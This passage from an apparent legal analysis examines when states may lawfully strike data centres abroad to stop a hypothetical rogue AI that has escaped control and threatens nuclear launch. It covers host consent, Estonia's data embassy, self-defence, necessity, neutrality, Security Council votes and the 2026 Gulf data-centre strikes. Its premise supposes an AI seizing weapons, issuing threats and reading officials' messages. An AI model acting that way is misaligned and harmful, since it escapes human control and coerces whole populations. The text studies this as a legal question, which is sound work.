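A strike could also bring about the attack that the host was trying to avoid. The striking state would be protecting its own city by putting the host's at risk without the host's agreement. It should at least offer the host whatever help it can beforehand, such as missile defence or time to evacuate, and try to disarm the weapons aimed at the host first. If the AI could destroy either city, the same number of people may be at risk whether or not the strike goes ahead.

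The host might refuse in public and consent in private, so that the AI has no reason to punish it. Pakistan offers a partial precedent. According to a leaked American cable from 2008, its prime minister said he would protest in parliament against American drone strikes and then ignore them. But an AI that intercepted the private message would learn of the deception, and other governments, unaware of the consent, would see an attack on a country that had refused. A rival of the attacker might believe the host's protest and come to its defence.

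### Foreign owners and data embassies

A company that owns computers abroad has to obey the host state's law. It may claim compensation if the host state shuts the computers down, but it cannot normally veto the shutdown. Its home government has no veto either, though it may be able to order the company to switch the computers off remotely.

A data embassy is different because the machines belong to a foreign state and a treaty protects them. People often describe it as a data centre abroad governed by its home state's law. Estonia has one in Luxembourg, under an agreement signed in June 2017, so that its government can keep working if its servers at home fail. Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, described it to Euronews (2019) as "our territory, our jurisdiction".

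The treaty does not go that far. Its text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), the bill that put it before Luxembourg's parliament. International and European Union law govern the treaty, and Luxembourg's law fills the gaps. The bill's explanatory note says that the data centre is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it. According to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Estonia had wanted a separate treaty so that it would not have to find out in court whether the convention covered servers.

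Even so, the treaty would complicate an emergency. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the site without Estonia's approval, and the servers are immune from legal process. The treaty presumes approval to enter if a fire or another emergency endangers safety and needs immediate action. A nuclear threat would surely qualify. But the treaty does not expressly allow the officials to switch anything off once inside, and it forbids any restriction on the site's communications, so disconnecting the site would break the treaty on its face.

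Luxembourg could reply that Estonia must not use the premises in ways incompatible with international law, but the treaty does not say that misuse ends their protection. Its remedies are also too slow for a crisis. Each side has two months to appoint an arbitrator, and ending the agreement takes 24 months. The quickest solution would be for Luxembourg to call Estonia and ask it to shut down its own servers.

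A striking state should ask both the host government and the government that owns the computers. According to Graham's manual, a host cannot consent to an attack on a third country's embassy or on its forces lawfully stationed there. Estonia's servers in Luxembourg are not an embassy or military forces, but they are state property that Luxembourg has promised to protect, and Estonia could argue that the same principle covers them.

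A rogue AI is unlikely to run in a room used to back up government records, so the agreement matters mainly as a model for other states. Monaco opened its own site in Luxembourg in 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. If a state put AI chips in such a site, the host would face the same problem with far more dangerous machines.

### The ally and the neutral host

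In the invented example, the ally already trusts the striking state and may share its intelligence, so it can prepare to shut down its three sites within hours. The ally should wait for the neutral host's answer before shutting them down, if it can, to avoid warning the AI.

The envoy to the neutral host should ask it to disconnect its two sites and cut their power. The host can then protect itself and others without opening its airspace to a foreign air force. It can present the shutdown as a matter for its own police and stay out of the crisis. If it doubts the evidence, it can reconnect the sites after its own experts have checked.

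Asking the host can make a later strike less likely to succeed if the host refuses and the AI finds out. Suppose that stopping the AI requires disabling all three of its sites in an allied country and both of its sites in a neutral one. The ally's shutdown is certain to work. If the striking state attacks the neutral host's sites without asking, each strike has a 0.9 chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it asks, is refused and then attacks the alerted AI, each strike has a 0.7 chance of success, and the chance that both succeed falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

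If the neutral host agrees with probability *p*, and its own shutdown always works, then asking gives a better chance of stopping the AI when

$$p + (1-p) \times 0.49 > 0.81$$

which means that *p* must be more than about 0.63. If the AI needs three sites, disabling either of the neutral host's sites is enough. A refusal then lowers the chance of success only from 0.99 to 0.91, so the striking state risks much less by asking.

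These figures cover only the chance of stopping the AI. They exclude the people a strike might kill and the damage to relations with a neutral country that might have shut off the computers' power if asked.

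## Legal grounds for striking without the host's consent

If the neutral host refuses to shut down its two sites, or the striking state has good reason not to ask, a strike needs a legal ground other than consent. Lawyers could argue for self-defence, the unwilling-or-unable doctrine, the plea of necessity, the law of neutrality, or authorisation by the UN Security Council. No government or court is known to have applied any of these to a rogue AI, and the precedents concern armies, rebels and, in one case, an oil tanker.

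Attacking the computers through a network might still count as a use of force. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, reports that a growing number of states would treat a cyber operation as a use of force, even without physical damage, if its effects were comparable to those of a conventional attack. Shutting down a large data centre could meet that standard.

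### Whether an AI can commit an armed attack

Self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack, and the response must be necessary and proportionate. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice used "scale and effects" to distinguish armed attacks from lesser uses of force. A nuclear explosion in a city would plainly qualify as an armed attack, so the argument would be about who or what had carried it out.

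On the traditional view, the right of self-defence arises only when the attacker is a state, or people whose conduct the law attributes to a state. The International Court of Justice leaned towards this view in its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied West Bank, which described Article 51 of the UN Charter as covering an attack by one state against another. In 2005 the court rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence against the Democratic Republic of the Congo because it could not attribute the rebel raids on Uganda to the Congolese government. But it declined to decide whether a state may ever defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

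A state is legally responsible for an attack only in narrow circumstances, as Tsagourias (2025) explains in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*. It is responsible for the acts of its own organs and of bodies it has given governmental powers. It is responsible for a private group's attack if it instructed, directed or effectively controlled the attack, if the group was standing in for a government that had stopped functioning, or if the state later adopted the attack as its own. The actions of an AI outside human control would meet none of these conditions unless a government adopted them, and neither silence nor congratulations would count as adoption. On the traditional view, a country facing a nuclear-armed AI that no state controls would therefore have no right of self-defence against it.

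Tsagourias rejects that result. He treats an armed attack as a factual event and notes that Article 51 does not specify who must carry it out. He adds that self-defence is older than the ban on force and grew out of a right of self-preservation that states used against private raiders as well as governments. A Security Council resolution of 12 September 2001 offers some support. It recognised the right of self-defence and condemned the previous day's attacks on the United States without addressing whether a state was behind them.

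Tsagourias's argument concerns organised groups of people, such as Hamas and Hezbollah. A sceptic could argue that a missile launched by runaway software is an industrial accident, against which nobody has a right of self-defence, but the comparison is weak if the AI has chosen a city and issued demands. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that the legal assessment of cyber operations increasingly depends on their consequences, partly because the intentions behind an opaque system may be impossible to establish. If that is right, the threatened state would not have to prove the AI's intent, but it would still have to show that the AI was the source of the danger, since bombing a data centre would not fix a faulty launch computer.

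The view that the attacker's identity does not matter seems better here, because the alternative would give a state the right to resist a nuclear attack by a foreign army but not the same attack by a machine. However, this is an argument about what the law should be, and the court has not adopted it.

Even if the AI counts as the attacker, a missile fired at it lands on the host's territory. Under Article 21 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a lawful act of self-defence is not wrongful. Tsagourias reads this as excusing the incidental violation of the host's sovereignty. The commission, a UN body of legal experts, left open how far Article 21 affects third countries.

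He also suggests that a strike aimed only at the attacker may not be a use of force against the host, since the striking state has no hostile intent towards it. Buchan argues that a breach of Article 2(4) does not require intent, though he says most writers think it does. One of his examples is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The pilots had an outdated map, but China told the Security Council that the attack was a blatant breach of international law "whether deliberate or not". As Buchan concedes, China did not cite Article 2(4) by name, so the example is suggestive at best, but a host whose data centre had been destroyed would probably agree with him.

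Tsagourias treats an armed attack by a non-state group as a plain fact, but when he considers whether the defending state has committed an armed attack on the host, he says no partly because it lacked aggressive intent. If intent matters, the striking state has to explain how an AI can have it. If intent does not matter, the host can say that it too has suffered an armed attack and may defend itself. Lawyers generally deny that anyone has a right of self-defence against lawful self-defence, but the host would dispute that the strike was lawful.

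### How close the attack must be

The main test for acting before an attack comes from a raid on an American steamer, the *Caroline*, which had been supplying rebels against British rule in Canada. On the night of 29 December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada, seized the ship, set it on fire and sent it towards the falls. At least one American died.

The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming", with no choice of means and no time to deliberate. In 1842 the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the standard and said Britain had met it. American protests to the rebels had achieved nothing, he wrote, and an American militia regiment had looked on while shots were fired from an American island. He expressed regret that Britain had not apologised sooner, and Webster let the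 matter drop.

Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and some states and lawyers read this to mean that an attack must have begun. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, describes the right to act against an imminent attack as widely recognised but debated in scope. Webster's formula, read strictly, requires the attack to be moments away, while a looser reading lets a state act if waiting would lose its last chance to stop the attack. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, defended a flexible approach in 2012, arguing that the concept of imminence would develop to meet new threats.

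A standing nuclear threat fits neither reading well. Nuclear powers have threatened one another with destruction for decades. If that alone made an attack imminent, any of them could lawfully strike another at any time. Article 2(4) bans threats of force, but Article 51 requires an armed attack before a state may use force in self-defence, so a threat can be unlawful without giving its target a right to strike.

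| What the AI has done | Strict reading | Last-chance reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gained access to the weapons but made no threat | Not imminent | Not imminent without other signs of an attack |
| Threatened to launch if anyone interferes with it | Not imminent | Arguable if the chance to stop it is about to disappear |
| Threatened to launch in 24 hours | Imminent only near the deadline | Imminent once further delay would make a strike too late |
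| Launched one weapon and begun preparing another | An attack has already occurred | An attack has already occurred |

In the earlier example with the 24-hour deadline, the striking state needed six hours to carry out an attack. Under the last-chance reading, it could act at hour 18, or perhaps slightly earlier to allow for error. A strict reader of Webster could object that six hours leave time for deliberation. But Webster's formula also refers to having no choice of means, and by hour 18 the state may have no other means left.

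Self-defence is hardest to argue when the AI threatens to launch only if someone interferes. The threatened state could avoid an attack, perhaps indefinitely, by leaving the AI alone, and a strike might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. The state would reply that it cannot rely on deterrence against a rogue AI as it might against a government. That fear is reasonable, but to justify a strike as self-defence, the state would need evidence that the AI was likely to launch anyway or was about to move beyond reach.

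Building a dangerous AI is much too early a stage to justify a strike in self-defense. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. The Security Council took a similar view of a future nuclear danger in 1981, after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and said it had acted to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The case for striking a rogue AI that already held nuclear weapons would be much stronger, because the weapons would exist and the AI would have said how it might use them.

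### Which sites a defensive strike could reach

Self-defence permits only the force needed to stop the attack, so the number of sites the AI needs affects whether a strike is lawful as well as how it is planned. In the invented example, if the AI needs at least four of its six sites and the ally can reliably switch off the three it hosts, attacking the neutral host is unnecessary and therefore unlawful.

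The case for striking the neutral host's two sites is strongest if the AI needs two or three sites, because the ally's shutdown would then not be enough. If the AI needs only one, a strike on the neutral host would be hard to call necessary unless the rival had also agreed to act or the strike would at least delay a launch.

Necessity is harder to judge when strikes on the ally's sites might fail, because a government could then call it necessary to hit the neutral host's sites too. But if asking the ally to cut the power to its sites, instead of bombing them, would improve the odds as much, the government has no need to attack a third country.

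Proportionality also limits what the striking state may do to the host. Preventing a nuclear explosion can justify a lot of damage, but not a wider campaign against the host's air force merely to make the operation safer. The law of armed conflict separately governs which buildings the striking state may hit and how.

### If the AI was a state's own military system

Carayannis and Draper distinguish a war that a state fights using a superintelligence from a war that a superintelligence fights on its own behalf. A military AI that has escaped its operators falls between the two, because the state that built it no longer controls it but may still be legally responsible for it.

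Under the 2001 articles, a state is responsible for its armed forces even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. An AI is equipment, not a soldier, so the rule does not clearly cover it, but the threatened state could argue that a government should not escape responsibility by replacing officers with software. The state that owns the AI might answer that it lost control through an unforeseen event. The articles excuse conduct that such an event makes unavoidable, unless the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. A government that had connected an AI to its nuclear forces would struggle to claim that it had done neither.

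It might also say that it never meant to attack anyone. Buchan explains that this defence would work if a breach of Article 2(4) required an intention to use force, because a missile launched by a technical malfunction would then not be a breach. He argues, however, that responsibility should be objective, which would make the owner's intentions irrelevant. States have not clearly settled the matter. After the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down in 1988, Iran insisted that the attack was deliberate, but added that even a mistake would have been unlawful because it was grossly negligent.

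If the attack is attributable to the state that owns the AI, even a lawyer who accepts only the traditional view of armed attack would allow self-defence against that state. The threatened state could strike computers on the owner's territory without first showing that the owner was unwilling or unable to act. It would still have to show that force was necessary, and the obvious alternative to force would be for the owner to shut the AI down.

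Attributing the AI's actions to its owner does much less to justify a strike on a third country. Suppose a nuclear power's military AI escapes and runs on rented machines in Malaysia. The nuclear power may have committed an armed attack, but Malaysia has not, so the striking state still needs a legal ground for using force on Malaysian soil.

Even a host that knowingly kept the machines running would probably not count as the attacker under the law as the International Court of Justice has interpreted it. Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, a state can commit aggression through its "substantial involvement" in an attack by an armed group, but in *Nicaragua* the court held that supplying weapons or logistical support was not enough for an armed attack. Judge Jennings dissented on this point, observing that logistical support may itself be crucial. It would be crucial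 to an AI, which needs little from a host except electricity, cooling and a network connection, but cannot function without electricity. A host that supplied these knowing of the nuclear threat would be doing more to enable an attack than many governments that arm rebels.

### The unwilling-or-unable doctrine

The "unwilling or unable" doctrine addresses the conflict between a state's right to defend itself against a non-state attacker and the rights of the country where the attacker is located. Its supporters say the striking state may act there if the host will not or cannot end the threat. The doctrine assumes that self-defence is available and specifies when the striking state may use it on another country's territory, so it does not establish that an AI can commit an armed attack.

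Deeks traces the idea to the law of neutrality, and in his letter about the *Caroline*, Ashburton had already relied on the failure of the American authorities to stop the rebels. Israel gave the same justification for attacks in Lebanon in 1981, as did Turkey for operations in northern Iraq in 1996. Deeks's test also covers how serious the threat is, whether the host had adequate time to respond, whether its proposed response would work, and how it has behaved in the past. A host with a record of helping in earlier crises should therefore get more benefit of the doubt than one that has broken its promises.

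Support for the doctrine is substantial but far from general. A survey by Chachko and Deeks, which Terranova summarises, lists ten states that have explicitly endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, Germany, Turkey and Israel. Belgium, Iran and South Africa have endorsed it implicitly. Others, such as France and India, have used force against armed groups abroad without clearly adopting the doctrine.

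Russia is among the ten states that have endorsed the doctrine, but its record shows that a state may not stand by its endorsement in a crisis. In 2002 Vladimir Putin used the doctrine's language when speaking about Chechen fighters in Georgia. In 2014, when the United States and its partners prepared to attack the Islamic State in Syria, Russia said that operations would be unlawful without the Syrian government's consent or the Security Council's approval. Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba objected too. In 2016 the Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 members, declared that states should not rewrite or reinterpret Article 51.

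The International Court of Justice has never ruled on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Its 2005 judgment in Congo v. Uganda is unhelpful to states that rely on the doctrine, because the court did not treat Congo's failure to act against rebels in a remote border region as toleration of them. A host that cannot find the AI in a data centre could likewise argue that its failure to act is not toleration.

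Critics also object that the striking state decides for itself whether the host has failed. No outside body has to confirm its judgement, and there is no agreed standard of proof. Supporters can reply that the same is true of self-defence generally, because a country under attack cannot wait for a court. But a country usually knows when it is under attack, while it is much less certain whether a foreign government could shut down a data centre by midnight. The striking state also has an interest in concluding that it could not.

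Terranova would remove "unable" from the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. She is concerned with armed groups that use AI as a weapon, not with an AI acting alone. She argues that many countries, especially the poorest, will be unable to stop such groups, and that the doctrine would then allow foreign force on their territory whenever their defences fell behind a new technology. She would let a state strike only if the host was unwilling to deal with the threat itself or to accept help that could reasonably deal with it. She also wants states to show that they can do better than the host before they intervene.

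Her proposal works well for a host that lacks the right engineers. Such a host could invite foreign specialists to cut off the AI and still be protected from attack. Her requirement that the striking state be better able than the host to stop the AI is also useful, because a missile may be no better at stopping a computer than the host's own electricians. Her concern for the poorest countries is less pressing for frontier data centres, which are mostly in rich or middle-income states, but a single copy of the AI could run almost anywhere.

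The proposal is hard on a blackmailed host, which counts as unwilling if it refuses both to act and to accept help. It also does not specify who decides whether the help offered is enough. Terranova deliberately avoids a fixed rule because nobody can predict what future threats will require. That is sensible drafting, but it leaves the decision to the striking state.

### The plea of necessity

A state that cannot claim self-defence might admit that its strike broke the rules and ask to be excused on the ground of necessity. This plea is separate from the requirement that self-defence be necessary. Article 25 of the 2001 articles allows it only if the state had no other way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The strike must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the state owed the obligation it broke, or of the international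 community as a whole. A state cannot rely on the plea if it contributed to the situation, or if the rule it broke excludes the plea.

The best precedent is Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967. The ship was carrying almost 120,000 tonnes of crude oil and lay in what were then international waters. After attempts to refloat it failed, Britain bombed it to burn the remaining oil. No state protested. Britain had offered no detailed legal argument, but the International Law Commission later cited the episode as an example of necessity.

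The case closely resembles that of a rogue AI in some ways. A privately owned object was threatening a country's essential interests, its flag state had no hostile purpose, and the government used force after other methods had failed. The plea of necessity also does not require an attacker, so the striking state would not have to prove that an AI can commit an armed attack.

Imminence may also be easier to show. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice said that a distant peril could be imminent if it was already certain and inevitable. That would help show imminence if the AI was sure to launch eventually, but not if it might never launch.

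But the *Torrey Canyon* lay on a reef outside any country's territory. Bombing a data centre in a neutral country violates the ban on force between states. Article 26 of the same articles rules out any excuse for breaking a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot contract out of it. Most lawyers regard at least the ban on aggression as a peremptory norm. Tsagourias says it is not yet settled whether the whole ban on force has that status, which leaves room to argue that a brief, limited strike with no hostile purpose could be excused.

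Belgium made an argument of this kind in 1999, when it pleaded necessity before the International Court of Justice for its part in NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The court later found that it had no jurisdiction and never ruled on the plea. One objection to Belgium's position is that the UN Charter already provides for emergencies through self-defence and the Security Council, and a further exception for any grave peril could leave the ban on force with little effect. A court is unlikely to accept necessity as a justification for a missile strike on an unwilling host.

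Even if a state could plead necessity, it would have trouble meeting the conditions. The strike must be the only way to avert the danger, and it would not be if the host could cut the power in time, even if waiting were inconvenient. The striking state might also lose the plea because it had contributed substantially to the emergency, for example if its own company built the AI or the AI had seized its weapons.

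Article 27 leaves open whether a state that succeeds with the plea must still pay for the damage. A neutral host that has done nothing wrong has a strong claim to compensation, and the striking state would be wise to offer payment early, which it can do without admitting fault. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and agreed to pay China $28 million for the building. Compensation for a large data centre would be far higher, even without counting its customers' losses.

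### The law of neutrality

Hague Convention V of 1907, which covers neutral countries in land wars, makes neutral territory inviolable. In return, a neutral country must not let either side move troops across its territory, recruit fighters there, or set up military communications stations there. If it fails to prevent such abuses, customary law has traditionally allowed the other side to act against enemy forces there, though the convention itself does not state that right.

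Hague Convention V of 1907 was written with telegraphs in mind, but two of its articles bear directly on data centres. Article 3 forbids a warring state to build a radio station on neutral soil to communicate with its forces. Article 8 says that a neutral need not stop a warring state from using telegraph and telephone cables, or radio equipment, that belong to the neutral or to private companies. A server hall built by a foreign army for its own use would look like the station in Article 3, but rented machines in a commercial cloud look more like the cables and radio equipment in Article 8, so the host might have no duty under the convention to cut them off.

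The telegraph analogy has limits, because a telegraph company carries messages, whereas a data centre running the AI would be where the attacker does its thinking. No treaty settles which comparison is right.

The larger obstacle is that the law of neutrality applies only in a war between states, and a rogue AI is not a state. Tsagourias regards extending these rules to non-state attackers as a considerable leap. The rules could apply if the AI was still legally part of another state's armed forces and had started a war between that state and the AI's target. Even then, many lawyers would say the strike must also satisfy the UN Charter's rules on self-defence.

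The law of neutrality also protects the host. Under Article 10 of the convention, a neutral state that resists a violation of its neutrality, even by force, does not commit a hostile act. A striking state that relied on this law would have to accept that the host could lawfully shoot down its aircraft if the strike did not meet the conditions for entering neutral territory.

### Security Council authorisation

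The Security Council could remove most doubts about the legality of a strike by authorising it. It may authorise force once it finds a threat to the peace, and it need not identify an armed attack or a responsible state. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, so it could surely find that a nuclear-armed AI is one too.

The council could also start with a milder step, a binding order for every member state to disconnect the AI's machines. The order would give a hesitant host legal and political cover, and a host that refused would be in breach of the Charter.

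A Security Council resolution authorizing force needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from the permanent members, which are China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. A permanent member that hosted the AI could veto force on its own territory, because the Charter makes parties to a dispute abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on enforcement. A permanent member might also veto force to protect an ally, or because it did not believe the evidence.

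The UN Security Council can act quickly. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened, in August 1990, but took almost four months to authorise force. A 24-hour deadline would require it to do both at once, on secret evidence, while the AI might be reading the delegates' messages.

Vague wording can help a Security Council resolution win votes but leave its legal effect unclear. After the November 2015 attacks in Paris, Resolution 2249 called on states to take "all necessary measures" against the Islamic State in the territory it held in Syria and Iraq, but only in compliance with international law. The resolution did not expressly authorise force, yet France, Denmark and Norway cited council resolutions when they explained their operations in Syria. A resolution on a rogue AI should specify whether it permits a strike, where, and until when.

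### Legality and acceptance by other states

An unlawful strike may still be legitimate, meaning here that other states accept it, and a lawful one may still cause outrage. An independent commission on Kosovo called NATO's 1999 campaign illegal because the UN Security Council had not authorised it, but legitimate because it judged that diplomacy had failed and that the intervention had freed most of Kosovo's population from oppression.

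Israel's attacks on two reactors show how much reactions to such strikes can differ. The Osirak attack brought unanimous condemnation. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in eastern Syria that American intelligence later identified as a reactor, and few governments protested. The legal case for such a strike had hardly improved since Osirak. But Syria had denied that the building was a reactor, so it could not easily complain about losing one, and Israel said almost nothing about the attack for years.

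Other governments might not protest a strike on a rogue AI, just as they did not protest when Britain bombed the wrecked tanker *Torrey Canyon* in 1967. They would have reason to fear the same AI, and many might be quietly relieved to see it gone. Their silence would not make the strike lawful or bind them to accept the next one. They could also quickly withdraw their acceptance if the evidence turned out to be as weak as it was for the 1998 US strike on the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan.

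### Reporting the strike

Article 51 requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. In *Nicaragua*, the court treated a failure to report as a sign that a state might not itself have believed it was acting in self-defence. A report puts the striking state's account on record before the state has had time to adjust it, but does not make an unlawful strike lawful.

The letter should identify the AI as the target and make clear whether the striking state accuses the host of anything. It should explain why the AI's attack was imminent, what the host was asked to do and how it replied, and when the operation will end. If the striking state cannot yet release its evidence, it can include a hash of the files.

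The table compares the legal grounds for each kind of host. An ally that withholds consent belongs in the column for the neutral host.

| Ground | Consenting ally | Neutral host | Nuclear-armed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | Not needed, because consent is enough | Arguable if an attack is imminent and the strike is necessary | The same, but clearer if the rival controls the AI |
| Unwilling-or-unable doctrine | Not needed | Arguable after a refusal or failure, but many states reject it | Legally the same, but the rival is likely to reject the claim |
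| Plea of necessity | Not needed | Doubtful as an excuse for force, and compensation may be due | Weaker, because a strike could endanger the rival's essential interests and world peace |
| Law of neutrality | Does not apply to an ally that joins the operation | Relevant only in a war between states | Relevant only if the rival is neutral in such a war |
| Security Council authorisation | Not needed, though it may increase acceptance | The firmest ground, if no permanent member vetoes it | Unavailable in practice if the rival has a veto |

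Governments often cite several grounds at once, but some grounds conflict. Pleading necessity implies that the strike would otherwise have been unlawful, which is hard to reconcile with a claim of self-defence. A state that strikes without the Security Council's approval would do better to base its letter to the Council on self-defence, explain why the host could not or would not stop the AI in time, and keep necessity as an alternative in case a court rejects that claim.

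## Whether a data centre is a lawful target, and what the 2026 Gulf strikes showed

A state with a legal ground for using force must still follow the law of armed conflict, which limits which buildings it may attack and how much harm it may cause to civilians. Lawyers had little practice applying these rules to commercial data centres until March 2026, when Iranian drones struck two of them in the United Arab Emirates.

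### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring countries. At about 4.30 p.m. local time on 1 March, "objects" hit an Amazon data centre in the Emirates and started a fire, according to a company statement quoted by 404 Media. The fire department cut the building's power, including its generators.

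Amazon later said that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the Emirates and a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, notes that Iran may have aimed at the Bahrain site and narrowly missed, or may have been attacking another target.

Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three physically separate zones within 100 kilometres of one another. If one building fails, others in its zone can usually take over. The drones hit two of the three Emirati zones, as Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* reports, and the remaining sites could not fully make up for the loss.

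The bank ADCB lost its app and contact centre. The taxi and delivery company Careem, the food-delivery service Talabat, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay and the trading app Sarwa also had outages or slow service. Most of them recovered within days by moving to Amazon sites on other continents, according to the business news site EnterpriseAM, which had to do the same with its own website. The Associated Press described the disruption as localized and limited compared with the worldwide outages that software faults have caused (*Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters*, WTOP News, 2026).

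The buildings took much longer to repair. At the end of April, 37 Amazon services in the Emirates were still disrupted, and the company expected recovery to take several more months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). In mid-September, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or copies (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

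Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, had attacked the sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. The Guards also said they had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supports the American military. No public evidence shows that any army was using these buildings, or that the strikes hindered a military operation.

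### Later strikes and the hosts' reactions

Moffet and Travers report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. The digital rights group SMEX says one of them reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guards. Iran's Tasnim news agency then published a list of about 30 sites in the region belonging to American technology companies, and in late March the Guards named 18 companies, including the Emirati company G42, as possible targets.

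A second Amazon site in Bahrain was damaged in April. On 21 July the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nobody had independently verified the claim when Altawell (2026) reported it in *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*.

By October, data centres had become targets in a second war. Russian attacks on internet providers and data centres in Kyiv in late September cut off about 100,000 households, according to Ukrainian officials cited in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest*. Ukrainian drones then hit three of Yandex's six data centres within a week, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026). Yandex is Russia's largest internet company, and one of the centres hit housed two of the three supercomputers on which it trains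 its AI models. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reports that by 23 October drones had also hit a data centre belonging to the bank Sber and a server farm belonging to the social network VKontakte, and that experts expected repairs to take months or years.

Besides dispersing the planned Abu Dhabi campus, the Emirati government was considering underground sites for future data centres, along with blast-resistant concrete and interceptors against drones and missiles, according to Reuters reporting in BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*. Bahrain made no immediate comment on the July claim. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued.

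These reactions are a poor guide to what a neutral host would do after a strike on a rogue AI. None of the strikes targeted an AI. Iran was already at war with the United States and Israel and was bombarding many other targets in both host countries, so the effect of hitting a data centre is hard to isolate. The hosts also had close ties to the United States. Bahrain is home to the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, and the Abu Dhabi campus is near an air base used by American forces, as the Iranian agency Mehr News' *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه* points out. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington itself gave the region's data centres a military role. A neutral host without such ties would have more reason to see an attack as unprovoked.

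### When a strike starts an armed conflict

Just Security concludes that Iran's bombardment began an international armed conflict with the Emirates and Bahrain. Such a conflict legally exists when one state engages in hostilities with another. Neither state has to declare war, and the 1949 Geneva Conventions apply even if one of them denies that a state of war exists.

Some of Iran's targets were American bases. If Iran had hit only those, it might have argued that it was fighting the United States on neutral soil and had no conflict with the host countries. That argument could not apply to its strikes on commercial data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain.

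War in the political sense depends on what governments decide to do, such as mobilising, breaking off relations or fighting back. A host could be in an armed conflict for an hour, protest, and do nothing more. Calling a strike a "limited operation" would not stop the law of armed conflict from applying, but the host might still choose not to treat the strike as a war.

Just Security did not need to settle whether a single strike is enough to start an armed conflict between states, because the Gulf strikes involved hundreds of drones and missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions, holds that such a conflict requires no minimum level of violence. A committee of the International Law Association argued in 2010 that the fighting must reach some intensity. The ICRC also holds that using force on a state's territory without its consent creates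 a conflict with that state, even if the attacker is aiming only at an armed group there. Some governments and lawyers disagree and recognise only a conflict with the group.

A striking state may struggle to argue that it was fighting the AI and not the host, because an armed conflict with a non-state opponent normally requires an organised armed group and sustained violence, and software may not count as a group. If there is no armed conflict with either the host or the AI, the law of armed conflict does not apply. Human rights law would then be the main restraint. It is much stricter about killing people who pose no threat themselves, although governments dispute how far it binds them abroad. The same problem arises if the host consents to the strike, because the two states are then not fighting each other.

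### The test for a military objective

Under the law of armed conflict, every object is either a military objective or a civilian object, and a state may deliberately attack only military objectives. The accepted definition is in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined it, but the definition also binds them as customary law. It has two parts:

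1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, the object makes "an effective contribution to military action".
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it, in the circumstances at the time, offers "a definite military advantage".

"Use" means what a building does now, and "purpose" means its intended future use. A data centre that processes military intelligence or runs military AI clearly makes an effective contribution, but one that only stores personnel files for civilian officials, such as park rangers, does not. According to Just Security, the first part of the test is fairly easy to meet, so the main difficulty is showing a definite advantage.

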